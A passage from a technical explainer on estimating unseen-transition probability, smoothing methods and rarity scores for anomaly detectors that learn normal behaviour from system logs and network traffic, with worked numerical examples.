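1. Choose a window size τ.
2. For each entry i, ignore all entries fewer than τ positions away from it.
3. Check whether the value of entry i occurs anywhere in the rest of the log.
4. Divide the number of entries that do not reappear by n.

A window size of 1 removes only the entry itself and gives the Good–Turing estimate. The calculation is fast because it needs only the first and last positions of each value. If both positions for entry i's value are fewer than τ positions from i, the value counts as missing from the rest of the log. In the sticky example, runs of the same entry last ten steps on average, and a window of 50 covers nearly all of them. WingIt then correctly estimates about 90%.

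The window must be long enough for the system to "forget" its earlier state. The mixing time T measures this: it is the number of steps after which the probabilities of being in each state are close to their long-run values, wherever the system started. With a suitable window, the squared error of WingIt is at most of the order

(T/n) log(n/T).

The log behaves roughly like n/T independent samples. The bound does not depend on the number of possible transitions, and no method can improve on it by more than the logarithmic factor in the worst case. But the guarantee is weak when the missing mass is small. With T = 50, the example log would be equivalent to about 200 independent samples, and the worst-case error would be around 7 percentage points before including constants and the logarithmic factor. *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2025)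 proves a sharper bound that shrinks when transitions with low counts have little total probability, as they should in a log of a fairly regular system.

A small-count version of WingIt counts an entry if its value occurs at most ζ times outside the window. It estimates the false positive rate of a detector that flags transitions seen at most ζ times, but its error bound is ζ + 1 times as large. Nakul and colleagues adapt it to transitions seen exactly k times and to a wider class of processes, including some hidden Markov models, in which the log records only the visible effects of an underlying state. They use the windowed estimate for low counts and the empirical frequency for high ones. With their setting, the switch would come after a count of 20 in a log of 10,000 entries.

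### Choosing the window

Pananjady and colleagues tested WingIt on sequences with 1.2n possible values, where the missing mass is large. When the entries were independent, using a larger window than necessary increased the error only slightly. On a sticky chain that repeated its entry half the time, Good–Turing's error did not fall as the log grew. A window of 8 solved this problem, but a window of 4 was too small. The best window was 4 for chains that repeated their entry 10% of the time, 16 for those that did so 50% of the time, and 64 for those that did so 90% of the time.

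An operator rarely knows the mixing time, so the paper suggests splitting the log into thirds and measuring what fraction of entries in the last third do not occur in the first. The operator then applies WingIt to the first third, doubling the window until the squared difference between the estimate and the measured fraction is at most τ/(n/3) times a constant, which was 1 in the simulations. For the example log, that would allow a difference of 1.7 percentage points at τ = 1, nearly three times the missing mass, so the procedure would probably accept Good–Turing even if it were badly wrong. A smaller constant would help. The operator can also calculate the estimate for several windows, since a steep rise shows that rare transitions occur in bursts.

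### Fixed and growing lists

When entries depend on each other, the chance that the next entry is new differs from the long-run missing mass. At the end of the sticky log, about 90% of all possible entries are missing, but the chain makes a fresh draw at the next step only 10% of the time, so the next entry has about a 9% chance of being new.

A detector with a fixed list has a false positive rate equal to the long-run missing mass. If the detector instead adds each new transition to its list after flagging it once, the relevant figure is the chance that the next entry is new. *Next-token functional estimation* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2026) estimates this chance by removing only the entries that follow entry i within the window and keeping all earlier ones. With this method, only the first entry in a run of 20 repetitions counts as new.

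The choice matters a great deal for a log with bursts. Suppose that ten transitions in the example log each occurred in a single run of 20 repetitions, and that the occurrences of all other repeated transitions are far apart. With a window of 20, the estimates would be as follows:

| Method | Entries counted as new | Estimate | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing | 60 | 0.6% | 300 |
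| Window after each entry (growing list) | 70 | 0.7% | 350 at first |
| WingIt (fixed list) | 260 | 2.6% | 1,300 |

The 1,300 false alarms would come in bursts, and an operator could reduce them by grouping repeats. With a growing list, the rate would fall from 350 as the list became more complete, but a foreign transition would raise only one alarm before the detector treated it as normal.

Nakul and colleagues prove that the squared error of their estimator is of order T/n for Markov chains, and that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. In simulations with sticky chains and with blocks of repeated entries, the windowed estimator converged to the right answer as the log grew, while Good–Turing and methods that add a constant to every count did not. Making the window too large again did little harm. For the sticky chain, the best window was about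 ten times the mixing time.

### When Good–Turing still works

Dependence between entries does not always cause a large bias. *How Good Is Good-Turing for Markov Samples?* (Chandra, Thangaraj and Rajaraman, 2024) shows that the size of the bias depends on how quickly the chance that a particular entry has not occurred falls as the log gets longer, compared with how common that entry is in the long run. An entry with a long-run share of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never occurring in 10,000 independent samples. In the sticky chain with p = 0.1, the chance is about 90%, because 10,000 samples contain only about 1,000 independent draws.

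They calculated this relationship for randomly generated transition tables and for tables derived from the *New York Times* and Dickens. In these cases it was regular enough across entries to explain why Good–Turing has worked well for language. Pananjady and colleagues found much the same with *A Tale of Two Cities*, which has 136,092 words and a vocabulary of 10,542. The missing mass fell from about 45% after 600 words to about 10% after 19,200, and every window they tried, including a window of 1, gave a similar error.

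System logs can resemble either case. English seldom repeats a word immediately, but retries, polling and loops produce the repetition that makes Good–Turing inaccurate. Chandra and colleagues also prove that, for chains whose next entry always comes from a mixture of two fixed distributions, the best achievable squared error is between 1/(nβ) and 1/(nβ⁵), up to constant factors, where β is the spectral gap. The gap is smaller when the effect of past states lasts longer. With β = 0.5, the range is 2/n to 32/n, so even for this simple kind of dependence, the amount of data an operator needs is quite uncertain.

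### What more data would buy

An operator with 300 false alarms a day may prefer to collect a longer log. Warrender and colleagues decided when to stop collecting by plotting the number of distinct sequences against the amount of data. Such a growth curve rises steeply at first and then flattens as new sequences become rarer.

For independent samples, the slope of the curve is the chance that the next entry is new, so its average equals the average missing mass. At the end of the example log, the slope is about 0.006, or six new transitions per 1,000. Calculating the slope is better than judging it by eye, because the end of the curve could look almost flat on a plot of all 10,000 transitions even though the detector would still raise 300 false alarms a day.

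The counts can also be used to estimate how fast the missing mass is falling. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates the change from one more sample as −2N₂/n². In its tests on two artificial distributions, this estimate followed the true rate closely and varied much less than the difference between successive Good–Turing estimates. For the example log, each further transition lowers the missing mass by 0.0000005. Another 1,000 would lower it from 0.60% to about 0.55% and avoid 25 false alarms a day.

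To look further ahead, Good and Toulmin proposed a formula in 1956 for the number of new transitions that will appear if the log grows by a further tn entries:

U(t) = N₁t − N₂t² + N₃t³ − …

The formula follows from the chance that a transition is missing from the first n entries but present in the next tn. For 1,000 further entries, t is 0.1. The first three terms are then 6, −0.25 and 0.015, and the later terms are negligible, so the operator can expect about 5.8 new transitions.

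This method stops working once the new data exceed the old. One day of live traffic is five times as long as the example log, so t = 5 and the first three terms are 300, −625 and 1,875. Each term multiplies a count by a power of t, which magnifies the chance error in the count. Methods that damp the later terms can extrapolate further, but the largest t they can handle grows only with the logarithm of n. All these methods assume that the new entries are independent samples from the same behaviour.

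Reducing false alarms to five a day requires the missing mass to fall to 0.01%. If the number of singletons stayed at 60, the log would need roughly 600,000 transitions, or 12 days of live traffic. It would take longer if new rare transitions kept appearing and the number of singletons rose.

A flat growth curve is also evidence only about the conditions under which the operator recorded the log. Forrest and colleagues, for example, saw the curve for sendmail flatten early, but they had constructed the messages themselves. A log recorded over three ordinary weeks can have a very low missing mass yet contain nothing from a job that runs at the end of the month. When that job runs, its transitions will arrive all at once, and neither Good–Turing nor any window within those three weeks can predict them.

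### Filling the gaps from program code

The source code of a program describes paths that the program can take even if it never took them during recording. Li, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AnomalyGen*, use the code to generate additional log sequences. They began by comparing public sets of logs with the message templates in the source code of six systems:

| System | Templates in the code | Templates in the public logs | Share |
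|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS (file storage) | 4,846 | 48 | 1.0% |
| Hadoop Common | 15,223 | 248 | 1.6% |
| OpenStack Nova | 2,060 | 59 | 2.9% |
| Zookeeper | 998 | 80 | 8.0% |
| Spark | 1,749 | 200 | 11.4% |
| MapReduce | 1,564 | 200 | 12.8% |

Li and colleagues argue that this lack of coverage is the main obstacle to detecting anomalies in practice. But the table gives the share of templates that were seen, and the false positive rate depends on how probable the unseen ones are. The HDFS set contains 11,175,629 messages, so even if all 48 of its templates were singletons, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass of templates would be only 0.0004%. The 99% of templates missing from the log must be extremely rare under the recorded conditions, unless they occur in bursts. They probably matter mainly when conditions change, for example when the operator enables a feature or a component fails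 in a new way.

AnomalyGen first discards every method that cannot lead to a log message, which cut the call graph of one version of Hadoop to 15% of its original size. It then works out the possible orders of the messages in the remaining methods. If every path to message B passes through message A, then A must come first. Messages in opposite branches of a condition cannot occur together. AnomalyGen then follows calls between methods and joins their messages into longer sequences.

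Some of these sequences are impossible, because a branch may depend on a value that the calling method never passes. An earlier tool, AutoLog, also generated sequences from code but could not check whether they were possible. AnomalyGen gives the relevant code to a language model, which rejects inconsistent paths and fills in plausible details such as block numbers. Fixed rules then label each sequence as normal or anomalous based on its severity level and keywords. In a manual check of 247 sessions, 11 labels were wrong.

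Li and colleagues added the generated sequences to the training data of 12 detectors and tested them on real logs. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged sessions that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous sessions that are flagged). They report the largest gain, from 0.818 to 0.970, for a neural network that predicts the next HDFS event, but the precision and recall listed with the higher score give an F1 score of only 0.87. The figures for one generated session per 1,000 real ones are consistent. The F1 score was 0.956, and precision rose from 0.807 to 0.949, so false alarms fell from 19% of flagged sessions to 5%.

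Most of the other gains were small. The deep-learning models improved by about 2% on average on each of the two systems tested, which is less than the difference between two scores reported for the same network with the same amount of generated data (0.956 and 0.921). More generated data was not always better. On Zookeeper, the network's score rose from 0.610 to 0.660 with one generated session per 1,000, but fell to 0.589 with equal numbers of generated and real sessions. The check by the language model seems essential, since without it the HDFS score was 0.814, slightly below the score with no generated data.

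A detector based on transition counts could use the code more simply, by keeping a list of transitions that the code permits and not flagging those. The list should stay separate from the counts, because the frequency of a transition cannot be read from the code, and adding sequences generated from the code would distort N₁ and n. The false positive rate is then the probability of normal transitions that are absent from both the log and the list, and the operator can estimate it by counting only the singletons that are not on the list. If the list contained 45 of the 60 singletons in the example log, the estimate would fall from 0.6% to 0.15%, or 75 false alarms a day. However, a foreign process could use any transition on the list without raising an alarm, including those from error-handling code that the healthy system almost never runs.

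## Giving probabilities to rare and unseen transitions

The Good–Turing estimate puts the total probability of transitions unseen in the example log at 0.6%, but it does not divide that total among them. A detector that compares probabilities with a cut-off needs a probability for each transition, and the empirical frequency of every unseen one is zero. Smoothing replaces these zeros by moving some probability from the transitions in the log to the missing ones. Most smoothing methods come from language modelling, the prediction of the next word from the words before it, where even millions of sentences lack many ordinary word pairs.

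The methods differ in how much probability they move and how they share it out. With a cut-off of 0.001, these differences can determine whether the detector flags a transition.

### Adding a constant to every count

The oldest method, which Pananjady and colleagues trace back to Laplace in 1814, adds one to the count of every possible transition. With m event types, the estimate is

P(v | u) = (N(u, v) + 1)/(n(u) + m).

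Chen and Goodman's *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (1998) demonstrates the effect on three short sentences that contain 11 different words. Empirical frequencies give "John read a book" a probability of 0.06 and "Cher read a book" a probability of zero, because no sentence begins with "Cher" and "read" never follows "Cher". Add-one smoothing changes the probabilities to 0.0001 and 0.00003. The second sentence is now only a quarter as probable as the first, despite its two unseen transitions. Under add-one smoothing, an unseen successor in any row has half the probability of one that occurred once, however long the log is.

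Add-one smoothing is still used. *TraceToChain*, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, applies it to the transitions of AI agents so that plausible exits from rarely visited states do not get a probability of zero. This is sensible in a model of how often agents fail, since a failure missing from a few traces can still occur. But in a novelty detector, add-one smoothing makes foreign transitions look more normal.

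A more general version adds a constant α, usually no larger than 1:

P(v | u) = (N(u, v) + α)/(n(u) + αm).

This formula has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the operator starts from a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over all possible rows whose density is proportional to the product of the terms P(v | u)^(α − 1). The formula then gives the expected probability of each successor given the data. With α = 1, all possible rows are equally plausible at the start. With 50 event types, this implies a 95% chance that any particular successor has a probability above 0.001. In most logs, only a few events ever follow a given state, and a smaller α fits this pattern better. With α = 0.01, the chance is about 8%.

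The prior has the same weight as αm visits to the state. Under add-one, that adds 50 imaginary visits to B's four real ones, so B's 49 unseen successors get 91% of the row's probability, even though the same event followed B every time. The 5,000 real visits to A outweigh the prior, but A's 40 unseen successors still get 0.8% in total, about 40 times the Good–Turing estimate for that row.

### One cut-off for states A and B

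Under add-one, the successor that followed A once has a probability of 2/5,050, or about 0.0004, so the detector flags it even though it occurred in normal operation. An event that never followed B has a probability of 1/54, or about 0.019, and passes. If the true probability of A's rare successor is close to its frequency in the log, that successor alone will cause about five false alarms a day.

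The estimate of 0.019 is defensible, because four visits to B rule out very little. But a well-documented transition can get the same estimate. A successor that followed A 93 times has a smoothed probability of 94/5,050, which is also about 0.019. The cut-off therefore cannot separate a transition known to be fairly common from one about which the log contains almost no information.

For a cut-off θ, the smoothed probability of an unseen successor is below θ only if

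n(u) > α(1/θ − m).

With α = 1, θ = 0.001 and m = 50, a state needs at least 951 visits before any transition from it can fall below the cut-off. A accounts for half of the 10,000 transitions in the example log, so at most five other states can have that many visits. In the remaining 44 or more states, no transition can fall below the cut-off, so a foreign process could make any transition there without raising an alarm.

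Adding history to the state makes this worse. If the 5,000 visits to A are split evenly among 50 two-event states, each has 100 visits, and an unseen successor has a probability of 1/150, or 0.0067. The detector then accepts every new successor of A, though it flagged them all when the state was a single event.

A smaller α lowers the number of visits required:

| α | Probability of an unseen successor of B | Visits needed before an unseen successor falls below 0.001 |
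|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 951 |
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 476 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 96 |
| 0.01 | 0.0022 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 1 |

With the same log, the operator can therefore make B's unseen successors pass or fail by choosing α. To choose α from data, the operator can set aside part of the log and take the value that best predicts that part. This value will reflect the states that occur most often there, which may not include B.

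The assumed number of event types has a similar effect. For the workstation that Ye and colleagues studied, a state needs 990 visits before add-one can flag an unseen successor if m counts only the 11 event types in the training log, and 717 if it counts all 284 possible types. The supercomputer log that Talukdar and colleagues parsed has 1,300 templates, so add-one would give every unseen transition a probability below 0.001, even from a state with no visits. At m = 5,000, even the event that followed B on all four visits would have a probability just under 0.001. Chen and Goodman note that an infinite vocabulary would reduce every add-one probability to zero. Language modellers avoid this by fixing a list of words and treating all others as a single "unknown" word, and an operator can do the same with event types.

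The effect of a 0.001 cut-off on smoothed probabilities therefore depends on α and m, which the operator chooses, and on the row total, which differs from state to state.

### Backing off to a shorter history

Add-α smoothing gives all 49 unseen successors of B the same probability, because nothing in B's row distinguishes them. Other rows can help, since in normal operation an event that makes up a tenth of the log is more likely to follow B than one that occurred only twice. Back-off uses this information by estimating the transition probability from a shorter history. If the state consists of the last two events, the shorter history is the last event alone. If the state is already a single event, back-off uses P(v), the share of all transitions that end in v.

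Chen and Goodman (1999), in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, distinguish two ways of combining the histories. Strict back-off uses the shorter history only for unseen transitions. Interpolation mixes it into every estimate:

P(v | u) = (1 − γ(u)) × N(u, v)/n(u) + γ(u) × P(v),

where γ(u) is the weight of the shorter history. They found that interpolation distributes probability better among transitions with low counts, because a count of one or two says little by itself.

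Witten–Bell smoothing, which originated in text compression, sets the weight from the number of different successors, r(u):

γ(u) = r(u)/(n(u) + r(u)).

Every successor was new the first time it occurred, so r(u) is also the number of visits that produced a new successor. The formula uses the past rate of such visits to estimate the chance that the next visit will produce another. For B, one visit in four produced a new successor, which gives γ = 1/5. If all 50 events are equally common, an unseen successor of B has a probability of 0.2/50, or 0.004, and still passes.

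Real events are not equally common, so back-off gives different probabilities to different unseen transitions. An event that makes up 10% of the log but has never followed B has a probability of 0.02 after B and passes. One that makes up 0.1% has a probability of 0.0002, and the detector flags it. The dividing line is 0.5% of the log, or 50 occurrences.

Back-off also helps with longer histories. Suppose A is again split into two-event states with 100 visits each, and three different events have followed one of these states. For that state, Witten–Bell gives a weight of 3/103 to the shorter history, which is the row for A. That row has many more observations, so an unseen successor has a probability of 0.00004 there if all events are equally common. The combined estimate is about 0.000001, far below the cut-off, whereas add-one gave 0.0067.

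The same idea fits into the Bayesian approach. If the prior expects each row to resemble the overall distribution of events and has the weight of κ visits, the estimate becomes

P(v | u) = (N(u, v) + κP(v))/(n(u) + κ).

Witten–Bell is the special case κ = r(u), so the weight of the prior grows with the number of different events that followed the state. This weight tends to be too large in rows with many observations, because most new successors appear early. For example, ten different events followed A, but only one of them did so just once. In A's row, Witten–Bell gives the shorter history a weight of 0.2%, ten times the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next successor is new.

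The main weakness of back-off for novelty detection is that it assumes an event common elsewhere is a plausible successor in the current state. A foreign process may consist entirely of common events in an unusual order. For a state with 100 visits and ten different successors, Witten–Bell gives the shorter history a weight of 0.09. An unseen successor that makes up 2% of the log, the average for 50 event types, then has a probability of 0.0018 and passes. Back-off therefore detects rare events in new places better than it detects common events in the wrong order.

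### Discounting the counts

Other methods begin with the observed counts and work out how much each should lose. Good–Turing discounting replaces a count c with

c* = (c + 1)N_{c+1}/N_c,

where N_c is the number of distinct transitions that occurred c times. In the example log, a count of 1 becomes 0.83 and a count of 2 becomes 1.8. The formula is reliable only if the numbers N_c are large. In the eight-call example from the first section, all seven transitions occurred once and none occurred twice, so every count of 1 becomes zero.

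Katz smoothing combines this discount with strict back-off. It leaves counts above a limit k unchanged, on the grounds that large counts are reliable, and multiplies each smaller count by

(c*/c − s)/(1 − s), where s = (k + 1)N_{k+1}/N₁.

The correction s makes the total removed from the small counts equal the total that Good–Turing assigns to unseen transitions. Katz suggested k = 5, but the example log gives only N₁, N₂ and N₃, which is enough for k = 2. A count of 1 then becomes 0.33 and a count of 2 becomes 1.2. The 60 transitions seen once lose 40 counts in total and the 25 seen twice lose 20, which adds up to the 60 assigned to unseen transitions.

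The unseen successors in each row share only the probability taken from the seen successors in that row. B's only seen successor occurred four times, which is above the limit of 2, so it keeps all of its probability and B's unseen successors all have a probability of zero. Chen and Goodman encountered the same problem in Katz's original method and added a small number of counts to such rows.

Katz smoothing also inherits Good–Turing's bias in logs with bursts. It leaves a count of 20 from a single retry loop unchanged, so it reserves too little probability for unseen transitions.

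Absolute discounting is simpler. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Kneser-Ney Smoothing*, explain it with an experiment by Church and Gale, who counted word pairs in 22 million words of newswire text and then checked how often the same pairs occurred in another 22 million:

| Count in the first half | Average count in the second half |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000027 |
| 1 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.24 |
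| 4 | 3.23 |
| 9 | 8.26 |

From a count of 2 upwards, the loss is about 0.75 whatever the count. A method can therefore subtract a fixed discount d from every count above zero and give the proceeds to the shorter history:

P(v | u) = max(N(u, v) − d, 0)/n(u) + (d × r(u)/n(u)) × P(v).

A common estimate for the discount is d = N₁/(N₁ + 2N₂), which is 0.55 for the example log. Witten–Bell instead reduces every count in a given row by the same percentage. Chen and Goodman confirmed on newspaper text that this takes too little from low counts and too much from high ones. Rare transitions therefore look more normal than they are. Witten–Bell reduces the count of 1 after A by only 0.2%, while absolute discounting reduces it by more than half.

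The next table compares the estimates when each method shares the probability for unseen transitions equally among events:

| Method | Successor of A seen once | Unseen successor of A | Unseen successor of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical frequency | 0.00020 | 0 | 0 |
| Add-one | 0.00040 | 0.00020 | 0.019 |
| Add-α with α = 0.01 | 0.00020 | 0.000002 | 0.0022 |
| Witten–Bell | 0.00024 | 0.00004 | 0.0040 |
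| Katz with k = 2 | 0.00007 | 0.000003 | 0 |
| Absolute discounting | 0.00011 | 0.00002 | 0.0027 |

With a cut-off of 0.001, all six methods flag both transitions from A. Only the two methods that give B's unseen successors zero probability also flag those successors.

### Counting contexts instead of occurrences

Kneser–Ney smoothing keeps the fixed discount but changes the distribution for the shorter history. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the reason with a sentence about reading that breaks off just before the word "glasses". "Kong" may be the more frequent word overall, but it occurs almost only after "Hong", so it is an unlikely ending. Kneser–Ney therefore replaces P(v) with a continuation probability:

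C(v) = (number of different states that v followed)/(number of distinct transitions in the log).

Chen and Goodman also derive this formula from the requirement that the smoothed table predict each event as often, overall, as it occurred in the training data. With the ordinary P(v), a word like "Kong" would receive its full share of probability after "Hong" and an additional share after every other word.

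Logs contain many events of this kind, such as a confirmation that always follows a particular request. Suppose the example log has 400 distinct transitions, and two events each make up 5% of the log. One has only followed A, the other has followed 20 different states, and neither has followed B. Absolute discounting with ordinary frequencies gives both events a probability of 0.0068 after B, so the detector flags neither. Kneser–Ney gives the event tied to A a probability of 0.0003, so the detector flags it, and leaves the other event at 0.0068.

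This distinction helps novelty detection because an event seen outside its only known context is good evidence of a change. It does not help with events that occur everywhere. If a foreign process uses only such events, their high continuation probabilities raise the probabilities of its transitions in every sparse row, which makes the process harder to flag.

Chen and Goodman's modified version uses separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more, because Church and Gale's pattern does not hold at a count of one. In the example log, the first two discounts are 0.55 and 1.02.

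### Why the best predictor of text may not be the best detector

Before neural networks took over language modelling, the comparison by Chen and Goodman was an important guide to these methods. They tested them on four collections of American English, with training sets that ranged from 100 sentences to 10 million. Earlier studies had typically compared two methods on one training set. Kneser–Ney and its modified version were the best at every size, and additive smoothing was generally much worse than even a simple baseline. Katz smoothing did better with large training sets than with small ones. Their measure was cross-entropy, the average surprise in bits per word of new text:

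H = −(1/T) Σ log₂ P(v | u),

where the sum runs over the T transitions in the test data. Lower cross-entropy also led to fewer errors in speech recognition, where a program has to choose between plausible sentences.

When unseen transitions are rare, average cross-entropy is a poor guide to how well a method will work in a novelty detector. In Chen and Goodman's newspaper data, unseen three-word sequences still accounted for about 40% of the cross-entropy after 10 million training sentences. In the example log, by contrast, only about 0.6% of new transitions are unseen. If a method made all their probabilities ten times too small, the cross-entropy would rise by at most 0.006 × log₂ 10, or 0.02 bits, which an operator comparing averages could easily overlook. Yet the same error would lower Witten–Bell's estimate for an unseen successor of B from 0.004 to 0.0004, so the detector would flag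 a transition it would otherwise have passed.

Test data of this kind also contain only normal behaviour. The score measures how well a method predicts which unseen transitions the healthy system will make next, but not how much probability the method assigns to transitions from a foreign process. Two methods can predict normal behaviour equally well and rank a foreign transition differently.

Chen and Goodman's detailed results are more informative than their overall ranking. For each count in the training data, they measured separately how much total probability a method gave to sequences with that count and how well it divided that total among them. Katz smoothing got the totals about right but divided them poorly among sequences with low counts. Kneser–Ney did better mainly because it divided the totals better, especially among unseen sequences. The totals help determine how many alarms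 a cut-off produces, and the division determines which unseen transitions set them off. An operator could run the same analysis on a log, but would need examples of foreign behaviour to find out whether dividing probability better among normal transitions also improves detection.

Repetition in the training data can also distort such comparisons. One of Chen and Goodman's training sets contained a long passage twice, which noticeably worsened the results of some methods. System logs that record the same job every night are far more repetitive.

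### Scoring by the past rate of new values

Some network detectors use only the rate at which new values appeared in training, not the probabilities of individual transitions. *PHAD* (Mahoney and Chan, 2001) describes a detector that learns the normal values of 33 header fields in network packets, such as addresses, lengths and checksums. If a field occurred in n training packets and r of them contained a value not seen before, the estimated chance of another new value is r/n. This is nearly the weight that Witten–Bell gives to the shorter history, and both estimates come from text compression. Mahoney and Chan acknowledge that r/n is probably too high, because most new values appear early in training.

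When a new value appears in a field during operation, the field's score is

t × n/r,

where t is the number of seconds since the field last had an anomalous value. The score of a packet is the sum over all fields with new values. The factor t deals with bursts. During training, PHAD adds each new value to its list, so repetitions do not increase r. During operation the list is fixed, and without t every repetition would score as highly as the first occurrence.

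Ignoring t, a new successor of A would score 5,000/10 = 500, and a new successor of B 4. The formula therefore also gives novelty after B a low score, but it requires neither α nor an assumed number of event types. Values that occurred in training always score zero, even if they occurred only once. This avoids the false alarms from A's rare successor, but the detector will also miss a rare event that suddenly becomes frequent. All new values of a field have the same n/r, so the formula cannot distinguish between them as back-off does.

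Mahoney and Chan tested PHAD on a public set of simulated network traffic from 1999. After seven days of attack-free training, it detected 67 of 201 attacks with ten false alarms a day. They also tried a version with add-one smoothing, which divided each field's values into 1,000 groups and scored a value by the inverse of its smoothed probability. It detected 8 attacks, while a version that used the same groups with the score t × n/r detected 64.

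Mahoney and Chan attribute the difference to t, since the add-one version uses average rates and ignores when a value last occurred. But the two versions also treat r differently, and none of the variants they list uses n/r without t, so the test does not separate the two effects. They report that add-one produced many tied scores, which the formula seems to explain. In 12.7 million training packets, the field that marks fragmented packets had two new values, while the source address had 293 additions to its list. The ratio n/r is about 6.4 million for the first field and 43,000 for the second. Under add-one, a value from a group absent in training scores n + 1,000 in either field, because both fields occurred in the same number of packets.

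PHAD's detection rate is partly an artefact. Many of the attack packets had a time-to-live value that never occurred in the training data. Each router lowers this value by one, and Mahoney and Chan suspect that the attacks came from a machine one step further away than the simulated normal users. Without the time-to-live field, PHAD detected 48 attacks.

A later detector, LERAD, applies the same score to values that depend on context. It searches the training data for rules such as "if the port is 80, the first word is GET" (Mahoney and Chan, 2003, *Learning Rules for Anomaly Detection of Hostile Network Traffic*). Each rule works like a row of a transition table, with the condition as the state and the permitted values as its successors. The rules do not account for how often each permitted value occurred. Mahoney and Chan argue that network traffic is too bursty to measure average rates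 reliably.

In the worked example, GET is the first word in both training sessions on port 80, so n/r = 2. The first violation, a session that begins with POST, comes five time steps after GET first appeared and scores 5 × 2 = 10. A second POST two steps later scores 4, and a HEAD one step after that scores 2. HEAD had never occurred before, but it scores lowest because it came soonest after another violation. A foreign process that makes several different new transitions in quick succession would receive a high score only for the first.

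LERAD also tests each rule before using it. It sets aside the last tenth of the training data and discards any rule that a new value violates there. This removes rules for fields such as client addresses, where new values keep appearing. The test would be crude on the example log. If A's singleton fell in the last tenth, which has a 10% chance, the detector would discard the row for A, its best-documented state. B would have about a 66% chance of no visits in the last tenth, in which case its row would survive untested, although B's small n/r limits the damage.

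The version of LERAD that examines whole connections detected an average of 95 of the 148 attacks in the simulated traffic at ten false alarms a day. About half of these detections appear to be artefacts of the simulation, whose training data contained only 29 client addresses. Mahoney and Chan also monitored a real university server, which had more than 24,000 client addresses. This version detected an average of 2.4 of the six kinds of attack present there, with the same number of false alarms.

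## Choosing the score that is compared with the cut-off

Smoothing gives every transition a probability, but a probability that is unusual in one state can be routine in another. Take two states that are not in the example log. State C has 40 equally likely successors, each with a probability of 2.5%. State D has two successors, with probabilities of 98% and 2%.

A detector with a cut-off of 3% flags D's rare step, but it also flags every step from C. A cut-off of 2.2% would flag D's rare step and none of C's. If C had 50 equally likely successors, no cut-off could separate C's steps from D's rare step, because all of them would have a probability of 2%.

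### Tail probability

The tail probability measures how much of a state's normal behaviour is at least as improbable as the observed step. It adds up the probabilities of all successors that are no more likely than the observed one:

T(v | u) = Σ P(w | u) over all w with P(w | u) ≤ P(v | u).

For any step from C, the sum includes all 40 successors, so the tail probability is 1. For D's rare step, it is 0.02. A cut-off of 0.03 on the tail probability therefore flags the rare step from D and nothing from C.

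This score also limits the false positive rate in each state. If the probabilities in the table are correct, a cut-off of 3% flags at most 3% of the normal steps from any state, because the tail probability of the most likely flagged successor includes the probabilities of all the other flagged successors. The same cut-off on the raw probability flags 2% of the steps from D and 100% of those from C.

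When the probabilities are estimated, the detector can flag one of C's successors even though all 40 are equally likely. In a log with 4,000 visits to C, each successor would occur about 100 times, but the least frequent would probably have a count near 80. Its estimated tail probability would then be 0.02, so the detector would flag it. Which successor is flagged depends on chance, but the false positive rate from C is 2.5%, still within the limit.

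Using the tail probability also makes the score of an unseen successor less sensitive to the assumed number of event types. With Witten–Bell smoothing and the unseen probability shared equally, an unseen successor of B has a probability of 0.004 if there are 50 event types and 0.00004 if there are 5,000. Its tail probability is about 0.2 in both cases, because the sum includes all the other unseen successors. The tail probability of an unseen successor of A is 0.0016. A cut-off of 0.005 would therefore flag new transitions from A, for which the log has plenty of data, and accept those from B.

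*The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) describes an early use of this score in an intrusion detector that the research institute SRI built for the US Navy. The detector counted the audit records a user had recently produced. In the paper's example, the count falls between 40 and 80 in 18% of cases, and three other ranges are less common, at 11%, 7% and 1%. A count between 40 and 80 therefore has a tail probability of 18 + 11 + 7 + 1 = 37%. The detector converted this to a value on the scale of a normal distribution, where 5% becomes 1.96, so that it could combine scores for different aspects of behaviour.

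### Ranks and relative surprise

A rank rule accepts a step if the event is among the g most likely successors and flags it otherwise. DeepLog, a neural-network detector from 2017, uses this rule. Ranks depend only on the order of the probabilities, which add-one smoothing, for example, leaves unchanged for the seen successors. But the same g applies to every state. With g = 10, the detector flags 75% of normal steps from C, while from D it accepts D's two normal successors and eight events that never follow D. Raising g to 40 prevents the false alarms from C, but the detector then accepts 40 of the 50 event types after every state.

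Another approach subtracts the state's average surprise from the surprise of the step, −log₂ P(v | u). The average is the state's entropy. BLOPIG's *Modeling as surprise* (2022) points out that this entropy remains even when the model is exactly right. Every step from C has a surprise of 5.3 bits, equal to the average, so the excess is zero. D's rare step has a surprise of 5.6 bits and the average for D is 0.14 bits, so the excess is 5.5 bits.

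John D. Cook's *A surprising result about surprise index* (2024) discusses the surprise index, an older measure of this kind that Warren Weaver introduced in 1948. The index divides the average probability of an outcome, Σp², by the probability of the observed outcome.

| Score | Any step from C | Common step from D | Rare step from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.025 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Tail probability | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
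| Surprise minus average (bits) | 0 | −0.1 | 5.5 |
| Surprise index | 1 | 0.98 | 48 |

Relative surprise fixes the problem with C but, unlike tail probability, does not limit the false positive rate. Suppose one event follows a state 51% of the time and each of the other 49 event types follows it 1% of the time. The surprise of each 1% event is 2.9 bits above the state's average. In a state with two successors at 90% and 10%, the surprise of the less likely one is also 2.9 bits above average. A cut-off of 2.5 bits would therefore flag 49% of normal steps from the first state but only 10% from the second.

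### What a rarity score assumes about foreign behaviour

All these scores use only normal probabilities. If the operator also knew the probabilities F(v | u) of the foreign process, there would be a best possible test. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from the 1930s, states that for a given false positive rate, no test has a higher sensitivity than one that flags high values of the likelihood ratio:

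L(v | u) = F(v | u)/P(v | u).

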